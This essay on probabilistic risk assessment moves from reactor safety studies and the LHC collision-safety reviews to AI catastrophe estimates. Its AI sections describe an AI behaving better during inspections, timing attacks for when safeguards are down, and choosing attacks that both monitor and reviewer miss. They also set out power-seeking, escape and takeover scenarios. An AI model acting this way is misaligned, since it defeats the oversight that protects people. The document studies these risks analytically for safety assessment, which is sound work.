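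In an example with invented numbers, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling then fails if both of its pumps fail, or if a valve they share stays shut. If each pump fails independently 1 time in 100 and the valve fails 1 time in 1,000, the emergency cooling fails about 1.1 times in 1,000. The sequence therefore has a probability of about 1.1 in a million per reactor-year. The analyst repeats this for other sequences and adds up the probabilities of those that end in a melted core.

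A real reactor has too many possible accident sequences to calculate them all. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) put the number at perhaps billions in a later review of the study, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Rasmussen's team screened thousands of sequences and kept the ones that seemed to determine the risk. They analysed two reactors in detail and applied the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980.

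| Event | One reactor, per year | 100 reactors, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The team put the uncertainty in these probabilities at a factor of 5 in either direction. They noted in the executive summary that the figure in the bottom right corner equals the chance of a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American population centre. The top row gives a much higher chance, 1 in 200 per year, which comes to 14% over 30 years if the reactors do not change. Both rows can be right because the team expected most core melts to kill nobody outside the plant.

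### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final study appeared, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to check for air leaks. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), the candle ignited a polyurethane seal around cables, and the fire damaged the cable spreading room and the Unit 1 reactor building. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* says that an operator in the control room, directly above the cable spreading room, took a call reporting that the lower room's roof was collapsing.

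Lewis and colleagues called the fire the most serious accident at an American commercial light-water reactor up to that time. It disabled a range of safety systems that engineers had regarded as independent. Seven of the eleven pressure relief valves failed early. The other four failed after five and a half hours, leaving the reactor with only one source of replacement water, a pump meant for another purpose and too small for the long term. Workers repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

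The safety systems failed together because the same fire burned their cables. Regulations already required the plant to keep such cables apart, but the builders had not fully complied. An analyst who multiplied the systems' separate failure probabilities would have wrongly assumed that the cables were separated as designed.

Readers of the study would not have picked out fire as an important cause of accidents. In an appendix, Rasmussen's team estimated that a fire like this one had a 1 in 300 chance of leading to a core melt. Lewis and colleagues objected that part of the calculation treated the failure time of the last four valves as random, which gave a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. But the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which ran out. The reviewers wrote that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol has a 15%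 chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

### The beta factor

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include a common cause in a calculation. Suppose a reactor has two identical safety components, either of which is enough to prevent an accident. Q is the probability that a given component fails when needed, and b, the beta factor, is the share of its failures that have a cause affecting both.

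Each component's failure probability then has two parts: bQ from common causes and (1 − b)Q from causes of its own. Both components fail if the common cause occurs, with probability bQ. They also both fail if each has a separate fault, with probability (1 − b)Q × (1 − b)Q. Adding the two gives

P(both fail) = bQ + ((1 − b)Q)²

The sum counts a few cases twice, but for small Q the difference is negligible. If Q = 0.001 and b = 0.1, meaning one failure in ten has a common cause, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081, so both components fail about 1 time in 10,000. An analyst who assumed the failures were independent would get Q², or 1 in a million, which is about 100 times too low.

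For three components, if the common cause disables all three, the second term becomes ((1 − b)Q)³. With Q still at 0.001:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that two of two fail | Chance that three of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

At a beta factor of 10%, a third component adds almost no reliability. The money would be better spent on reducing the beta factor, for example by using components of different designs or putting them in different places. After Browns Ferry, American regulators required plants to separate redundant safety cables and equipment by at least 20 feet of clear space or install fire protection between them, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

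The danger of assuming that failures are independent was already apparent in the 1960s. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes an estimate that the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, obtained from a California contractor. The contractor put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 trillion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having such an accident. The commission attributed the error largely to uncertainty about common causes of failure and did not publish the work.

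Rasmussen's team did allow for common causes, but its method sometimes removed most of their effect. One calculation concerned three neighbouring control rods, which must slide into a reactor to stop the chain reaction. Each rod had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a trillion. If the other two also failed in 1% of the cases where one did (a beta factor of 1%), the chance would be 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, 1 in a billion.

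Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the two figures would have given a result 500 times higher. They preferred an estimate based on experience, including a test in Germany that had found the entire shutdown system of an American-designed reactor inoperable. That one observed failure in 659 reactor-years is weak evidence, but it implied a failure probability four to five times the study's estimate.

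### What the Lewis review concluded

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator in 1975, set up the review in 1977 after complaints from Congress. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired a group of seven that included past critics and defenders of the study. They praised the method and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". Lewis repeated both points in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, and said he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

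Wider error bounds can raise the expected risk even if the central estimate stays the same. The study reported medians and usually assumed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. If the factor of 5 marks a 90% range, the mean is 1.6 times the median. A factor of 10 would make the mean 2.7 times the median, and a factor of 30 would make it 8.5 times. The expected number of accidents across many pathways is the sum of the means, so adding the medians gives too low a total, and the shortfall grows with the uncertainty.

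The reviewers found that some errors overstated the risk. The team had often chosen cautious values out of regulatory habit, and had given little credit to operators' ability to improvise, which had saved Browns Ferry. Other errors, involving common causes, missing accident sequences and poor data, understated the risk, and nobody could say which set of errors was larger.

Lewis and colleagues also criticized the study team for looking for common causes mainly in sequences that had already passed its screening. A common cause can make a sequence important even if it looked negligible at screening. An analyst who assumed independence would reasonably discard the 1-in-a-billion triple failure in the table above, but a beta factor of 10% raises its probability to 1 in 10,000. Lewis and colleagues recommended concentrating on the initiating events themselves, and listed fires, earthquakes, acts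 of violence, explosions, electrical failures, human error, floods and tsunamis, and storms.

Discarded sequences can also matter if there are enough of them. Ten thousand sequences, each with a probability of 1 in a billion per year, would together add 1 in 100,000 per year, a fifth of the study's core-melt total. Rasmussen's team said the combined probability of the sequences it had left out was small. The reviewers had no reason to doubt this but had not checked it.

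They disagreed about accident sequences that nobody had thought of. Some members believed these might at most multiply the total by a small factor, because several hundred reactor-years of operation had revealed few precursors of unforeseen accidents, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could be highly confident that the known and unknown sequences of such a complex system added up to much less than the limit set by experience.

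### The regulator's response and Three Mile Island

In January 1979, the commission's chairman sent Congress a policy statement that accepted the findings (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method. Its staff could compare accident sequences or reactor designs, but could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision. This was close to earlier practice. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, engineers before Rasmussen used fault-tree totals only to compare designs, because the totals could be very wrong.

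Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. According to Bartel, pumps in the secondary cooling system failed, and the backup pumps did not help because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, although the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve, the operators misread the situation and turned off the main coolant pumps, and the fuel began to melt. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

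Rasmussen's team had identified both small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a core melt. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The analysts had listed this kind of accident and ranked it highly, but the regulator had been slow to act. Three Mile Island is therefore a poor example of an unlisted pathway. *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's short history by its historian Thomas Wellock, credits the accident with reviving risk assessment, since the commissions that investigated it called for more such assessment.

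Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group who later directed the regulator's research, said about 40 years after the study that it had missed no important accident sequence. His view carries weight because he had criticised the study, but it depends on what counts as a sequence. For example, the Three Mile Island accident counts as a "small loss of coolant", but that description leaves out the misleading indicator light. A study can also list a sequence but give it too low a probability. The Lewis group was not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the study said.

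### Completeness uncertainty

Analysts now use the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about the total risk that arises because the model leaves things out. It differs from doubt about a pump's failure rate, which better data can reduce, and from doubt about how to model a known effect. Lewis and colleagues said that a fault tree can never be complete in the mathematical sense. An analyst can try to show, with reasonable assurance, that the omissions are small.

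Rasmussen's team argued for this from physics. A large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and the fuel can melt only if it produces more heat than the cooling removes. The analysts could work backwards from a small number of physical conditions, which is much less likely to miss accidents than brainstorming them. But the argument does not identify every way the cooling might fail. Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) wrote in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* that many things that seemed evident after the fire "were not evident previously". Saul Levine had run the Reactor Safety Study from day to day.

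Current American guidance separates known omissions from unknown ones. The 1975 study, for example, considered only reactors at full power, so accidents during shutdown were a known omission. The analyst can add the missing part to the model, show with a deliberately pessimistic calculation that it could not change the decision, or limit the decision to matters that the omission does not affect. No calculation can cover accidents that nobody has imagined, so for those the commission relies on several layers of protection, generous safety margins and monitoring of plant performance. A plant owner who proposes a change must preserve these safeguards and show that the calculated risk rises very little.

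Regulators therefore leave room for unlisted pathways, usually without giving them a probability. They treat the calculated total as one input, so a plant cannot pass on that number alone. A safety case that only compares the sum of its listed pathways with an acceptance threshold lacks this protection, so it would need either an explicit allowance for missing pathways or a threshold well above the calculated total.

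### Predictions and the record

In 1978, there was too little operating experience to test the estimate of 1 in 20,000 well. The largest American commercial reactors had accumulated about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true frequency had been 1 in 500 per reactor-year, 40 times the estimate, there would have been a 55% chance of seeing no core melts in that time.

Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the study's rate, about one core melt would be expected. Five large power reactors have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, at the edge of the study's factor of 5. But a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima by cutting off the power for cooling. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives three, or about 1 in 6,700 reactor-years.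 If the study's figure were exactly right and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more would be about 8%.

Defenders of the estimates object that Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that the study never covered. American reactors have had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. The study's estimate implies an average of a quarter of a melt over that period, which gives a 22% chance of at least one. Critics can cite early and experimental reactors in response, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, where some fuel melted in 1966. However, because safety improved after each accident, the old record may overstate the risk at today's plants.

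The record is harder to reconcile with the view that the study was far too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute and argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. If that applied to the core-melt figure, the chance of a core melt in 5,000 American reactor-years would have been only 2%. The same report found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so it agreed with Lewis about the uncertainty.

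Operating experience cannot confirm the much lower core-damage frequencies that designers now calculate. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, part of the safety documentation for a British reactor design, still uses event trees and fault trees to calculate a core-damage frequency per reactor per year. Whether that frequency were 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, 20,000 reactor-years of operation would most likely contain no core melt. In its 1979 instructions to staff, the commission warned that it is difficult to place high confidence in estimates far below what experience can support.

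### Reactors and AI systems

Several researchers have proposed probabilistic risk assessment for AI, and the logic of the diagrams transfers easily. A developer can trace how a harmful action would get past each safeguard, add up the probabilities of the pathways, and look for causes that would defeat several safeguards at once. Techniques for aligning AI systems may themselves share weaknesses that make them fail together. The exercise can be useful even if nobody believes the total. For example, Rasmussen's team found that a check valve problem contributed most to the risk of a core melt in one of the two reactor types it studied, and the affected plants had dealt with the problem by 1978.

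The numbers are much harder to transfer to AI. Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement for individual steps when the experts had long experience of similar events, but worried about steps with no experience behind them, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. Many steps in an AI pathway also lack that experience. Developers can measure how often a monitor misses planted attacks, but they have no record of how often a deployed model attempts a serious one. They also have no equivalent of the rule that the fuel must melt first. DeepMind's claim that severe harm from scheming requires stealth would be one, but its outside reviewers found pathways that seemed to need no exceptional stealth.

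An AI system that was trying to cause harm might also plan, which reactor components cannot do. It might wait until a backup safeguard was out for maintenance, or behave better during inspections. The nearest nuclear equivalent is sabotage, and pump failure rates are of little use in predicting what saboteurs will do.

Planning undermines the screening of unlikely sequences. An analyst can discard a 1-in-a-billion combination of failures if it can only happen by chance, but an adversary could cause it on purpose. Planning also undermines the beta factor. Suppose a monitor and a human reviewer missed attacks independently in tests, so that only 0.04% of a large set got past both. That figure would be a fair estimate of the risk if the model chose its attacks at random. But if the model could work out which attacks both safeguards miss, it could use only those, and the safeguards would stop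 none of them.

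## The Large Hadron Collider safety review and the chance that an argument is wrong

Reactor engineers can measure how often pumps fail, but the physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider had no comparable data, because the feared disasters involved objects that nobody had ever seen. The collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started, CERN commissioned five physicists, four of them from its own theory division, to update a 2003 safety study. Their report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), examined four feared disasters and found no danger in any of them.

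Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. If it isn't, a collision might create a bubble of a lower-energy state, which would expand and could destroy the universe. A magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, might break up the protons it encountered. A strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in a heavier type of quark, might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter. If space has hidden extra dimensions, two colliding protons might form a microscopic black hole that stayed inside the Earth and consumed it.

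Some of the reviewers' rebuttals were specific to one disaster. Monopoles that destroy protons should be about 70 billion times too heavy for the collider to make. Strangelets are very unlikely to form in collisions between nuclei because the heat would melt them, and CERN reported in 2011 that the collider's first data on such collisions confirmed key parts of this argument. Black holes should evaporate almost at once by emitting Hawking radiation, which most physicists accept although nobody has observed it directly. These rebuttals have little in common. The temperature of a collision is irrelevant to monopoles, for example, and none of the three rebuttals would rule out a disaster that nobody had thought of.

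### Collisions that have already happened

The reviewers also had an argument that applied to all four disasters. Cosmic rays are particles that reach the Earth from space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can provide. A cosmic-ray proton with an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts that hits a proton at rest produces a collision equivalent to one in the collider. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ rays at or above that energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second, which amounts to more than 3 × 10²² collisions over the whole surface in 4.5 billion years. The reviewers expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the collider's two major detectors over its lifetime, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 collider lifetimes on the Earth. The figure is about a billion for the Sun and about 10³¹ for all the stars in the visible universe.

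If collisions like those in the Large Hadron Collider could destroy planets or stars, cosmic rays would already have destroyed a great many. This argument doesn't depend on how the destruction would happen, so it also covers disasters that nobody has listed. Ellis and colleagues wrote that their method could be extended to "other exotic phenomena" that might cause concern in future.

Physicists later proposed a danger of this kind. *Higgs boson cosmology* (Moss, 2015) describes calculations in which a tiny black hole triggers the decay of the vacuum, much as a speck of dust can start a droplet forming in a cloud. The 2008 review had discussed black holes and vacuum bubbles separately, but not the possibility that one could cause the other. Bloomfield and Rushby warned about this gap, in which an analyst covers two hazards but forgets their combination. The usual reassurance that small black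 holes evaporate did not address the danger, because in these calculations the vacuum decays first. Moss instead relied on the cosmic-ray argument, by which the collider could be judged safe whether or not black holes trigger vacuum decay. *Black holes don't source fast Higgs vacuum decay* (2022) has since argued that the effect is negligible.

The argument can also hold despite large errors in its inputs. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 100,000 collisions between cosmic rays above 10²⁰ electronvolts had occurred in the region of space and time that could have affected us. Mack and McNees (2018), in *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes*, repeated the estimate with newer measurements and got a few thousand. Even a few thousand are enough for the argument, and a head-on collision of this kind would release over ten million times as much energy as one in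 the collider.

### Repairs to the cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are good evidence only if the objects they produce behave like those the collider produces, but the two kinds of object differ in speed. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light. The collider's beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so the collider could create something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap. A dangerous object made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the planet, in which case the Earth's survival would be no evidence that a slow one is harmless.

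Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, worked out when this matters. Electrical forces would slow a charged black hole enough for it to stop inside the Earth or, if it were heavier, inside the Sun. A neutral one would hit something only about once while crossing the Earth, and even the Sun could not stop it. The original argument therefore failed for black holes that were stable and neutral.

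Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars, which could stop such black holes. In the theories at issue, gravity is unusually strong below a certain distance and has its usual strength above it. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a trapped black hole would need longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to grow dangerous inside the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be over a billion years old. At least one of these arguments therefore applies at any distance, and both apply between 1.5 and 20 nanometres. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. In some versions of the theories with one extra dimension, no white dwarf as heavy as the Sun could have lasted more than a few thousand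 years.

Correlation also makes this disaster less likely. A dangerous black hole not covered by the original argument must fail to evaporate but still lose its electric charge. Physicists explain both processes by similar quantum principles, so if those principles are wrong and black holes do not evaporate, they probably do not lose their charge either. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth or Sun.

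Another problem with using the Earth's survival as evidence is that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare survival is (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*). White dwarfs avoid this bias because we would still be here to notice if distant ones had vanished. The bias remains for vacuum decay, because a vacuum bubble would expand at the speed of light and kill observers at the moment they could first see it. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the Earth's age, since most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours if vacuum decay were frequent. They concluded that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years, and that the risk from accelerators is below 10⁻¹² per year.

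In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent replied that this correction contained "a fundamental error". He argued that if catastrophes can only strike a planet after it forms, its chance of surviving a given period is the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the rate of catastrophes. This seems right for black holes and strangelets. It is less convincing for vacuum decay, the case that needed the argument, because a bubble would also prevent planets from forming. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that natural collisions would cause disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, but under the most cautious assumptions in the source they relied on, the factor was only 10.

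Critics have treated these revisions as a reason for distrust. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history of the dispute, doubts about Hawking radiation had weakened the 2003 study before CERN commissioned the new one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticizes physicists for abandoning safety arguments as they failed and adopting new ones. Replacing a weak argument with a better one is normal in science, and the new arguments were stronger. But the history also shows that experts can be confident in a safety argument that turns out to be flawed.

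### "Probing the Improbable"

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this concern into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The chance that matters for a decision is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

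Suppose P(X|A) is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The first term is just under 10⁻⁹, and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is about one in a million, which is about 1,000 times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so lowering the report's figure further would hardly change the total.

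Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into wrong theories, wrong models and wrong calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory of his time did not yet include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a contribution from lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

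To estimate how often arguments are flawed, "Probing the Improbable" cites a 2007 analysis of retractions in a biomedical database. About 6 papers in 100,000 had been retracted, but the estimated rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The paper also cites findings that hospitals got drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time and that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

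These figures are only a rough guide to a physics safety review. Many of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, which need not affect a conclusion, while retraction counts leave out flaws that nobody has noticed. The record of collider safety arguments is more relevant, though it is short. One influential argument about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an earlier machine at Brookhaven in the United States, used about 30 steps to reach a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%. RHIC had also been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the survival bias.

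Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found simpler mistakes in the papers on RHIC. One group bounded the risk at 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the machine's ten-year life and added that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, so the bound allowed a chance of about 63% that the Earth would be destroyed at some point. Another group wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. Both groups were experts assessing a possible global catastrophe, and both misjudged what their own numbers implied. Their mistakes do not show that RHIC was dangerous, because an upper bound on a risk is not an estimate of it.

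### If the argument is flawed, how likely is disaster?

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If a student proves a correct theorem badly, the theorem remains correct. Everything therefore depends on P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues call the hardest part of the formula to estimate. With the other two numbers as before:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
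|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

In the last row, doubt about the argument makes no difference. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an online essay, gives the example of someone who calculates Bob's chance of winning a lottery. That person may have misunderstood how the lottery works, but such a mistake is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else, so Bob's chance stays the same.

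Michelangelo Mangano made a related objection when Ord presented the work. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, he said, "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord replied that the analysis was meant only for experiments that threaten humanity's existence. That explains when the extra analysis is worth doing, but it does not identify which experiments pose such a threat. The paper gives a better answer, which is that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Even if an argument that pencils are safe were full of errors, those errors would give no one a reason to worry.

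The collider is somewhere between the pencil and a known hazard. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from it, which, with 6.5 billion people alive, means a risk below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

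Such an argument seems available for black holes, at least. Even if Giddings and Mangano had made a mistake about white dwarfs, disaster would require gravity to become strong at the collider's energies and black holes not to evaporate. If an assessor gave these a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 1,000 chance, and treated them as independent, P(X|not A) would be at most 1 in 100,000, well below 0.15%. Experiments have since made the first condition less likely. *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) reports that searches at the collider have found no microscopic black holes. But an assessor cannot keep multiplying probabilities until the risk vanishes, because the physicists' error might be in a theory that supports several of the steps.

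The formula also helps compare a shared argument with separate ones. Suppose four disasters each have their own rebuttal, each rebuttal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and each disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if its rebuttal is flawed. The four risks add up to 4 in a million. If a single argument covers all four and is just as likely to be flawed, the total is still about 4 in a million, because one flaw would leave all four disasters possible. The shared argument therefore gives no more protection against the listed disasters, unless reviewers check it more thoroughly because so much depends on it. It does, however, also cover unlisted disasters. A flaw would leave those possible too, which is a reason to examine any shared claim closely, including those in Anthropic's risk reports on its AI models.

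A second argument can make the estimated risk much lower if it does not share the first one's flaws. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻⁹ if at least one of two arguments is sound and 1 in 1,000 if both are flawed. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed one time in a million, and the total risk is about 2 in a billion. If 1% of each argument's flaws also affect the other, as in the beta-factor model for reactor components, the total is about 12 in a billion. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations independently, and having a "red team" argue for the danger against a "blue team" that tries to assess it objectively.

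## The dispute between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates of AI catastrophe

The physicists who assessed the collider had evidence from billions of years of natural collisions. People who forecast AI catastrophe have no such record, so they often break the future into parts, estimate a probability for each and combine the results. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for a catastrophe and arrived at about 5%. Nate Soares listed things that must all go right for humanity to avoid one, and put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. Critics of each estimate suspect that the structure of the list strongly influenced the result.

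### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered a single route to existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The route starts with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy, and that can plan with an accurate picture of what power would let them do. Power is useful for almost any objective, so such a system might try to take it from people if its objectives were faulty. Carlsmith split the route into six premises and estimated the probability that each would come true by 2070, given the ones before it.

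| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
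| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. He also tried low and high probabilities for the premises, which gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% but did not give new probabilities for the premises. Raising the probabilities that such systems will be feasible and in demand to 100% would give 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or 9.9%, which is close to his new estimate.

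Carlsmith gives his first three premises, on feasibility, incentives and the difficulty of building safe systems, a joint probability of 20.8%. No evidence about trillion-dollar accidents or takeovers could push the total above that, so someone who puts the risk at 50% must disagree with at least one of those three. Rohin Shah put his own numbers into the argument in the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%.

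Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave his own estimates for a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument from the report's appendix.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
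| Deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Both columns multiply probabilities for the same premises, so the structure alone cannot explain the difference between 5% and 77%. If Carlsmith adopted only Soares's figure for feasibility, his total would rise to 6%. It would rise to 12% if he adopted only the figure for the difficulty of building safe systems, and to 22% if he adopted only the one for catastrophe.

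Part of the gap concerns warning shots, meaning accidents bad enough to make people act. Carlsmith expects a good number of them before any disaster, and he pointed to the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares thinks that few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a warning shot may never come. If one does, he expects governments to fail to act on it. He cites the world's failure to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, after COVID-19. Rearranging the premises would not settle this disagreement, because it is about AI and politics.

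### Separate ways to fail

Kaj Sotala had already argued that discussions of AI risk relied too much on one story, in which a research group builds a superintelligent AI that escapes and takes over the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala conceded to critics that such a detailed story was improbable, then listed alternatives to each detail. An AI might escape by manipulating people, or its owners might release it for profit, on principle or out of misplaced confidence. It might need skill only at hacking, persuasion or biological weapons, and there might be one AI or many.

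Different combinations give different scenarios. In one of Sotala's examples, companies and governments hand over functions until AIs make all the decisions. In another, many fairly weak AIs attack early because each would have even worse odds if a stronger rival moved first. In a third, Google follows a strategy AI's advice until society can no longer stop the company.

Sotala's analysis shows that refuting the classic story does not refute the others. However, it assigns no probabilities, and counting scenarios cannot replace them because each scenario requires several details to be true together. Sotala also included catastrophes that kill ten million people without ending humanity's prospects. This category is wider than Carlsmith's, so two people with identical beliefs about AI could report very different risks depending on which definition they used. A comment on Carlsmith's *Draft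 report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that defining a risk narrowly excludes some dangers and lowers the estimate.

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, listed what humanity would need to get right. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. Soares named about 16 conditions, in three groups:

- **The state of the world:** some way of using AGI to prevent disaster must exist, and a leading organisation must know of it, accept it and have time to carry it out.
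- **Technical work:** researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of this before they have an AGI to study.
- **The organisations involved:** managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and staff must not leak the technology.

Soares argued that failure in any one area could be enough for ruin, though he allowed that success in one area might sometimes make up for failure in another. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, not counting deliberate misuse.

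Soares gave no probabilities for the separate conditions. If there were 16 independent conditions, each 87% likely, humanity would have an 11% chance of meeting them all, so the risk can be near 90% even when each condition looks likely. Soares did not calculate his estimate this way because he thinks the conditions are correlated. A civilisation competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

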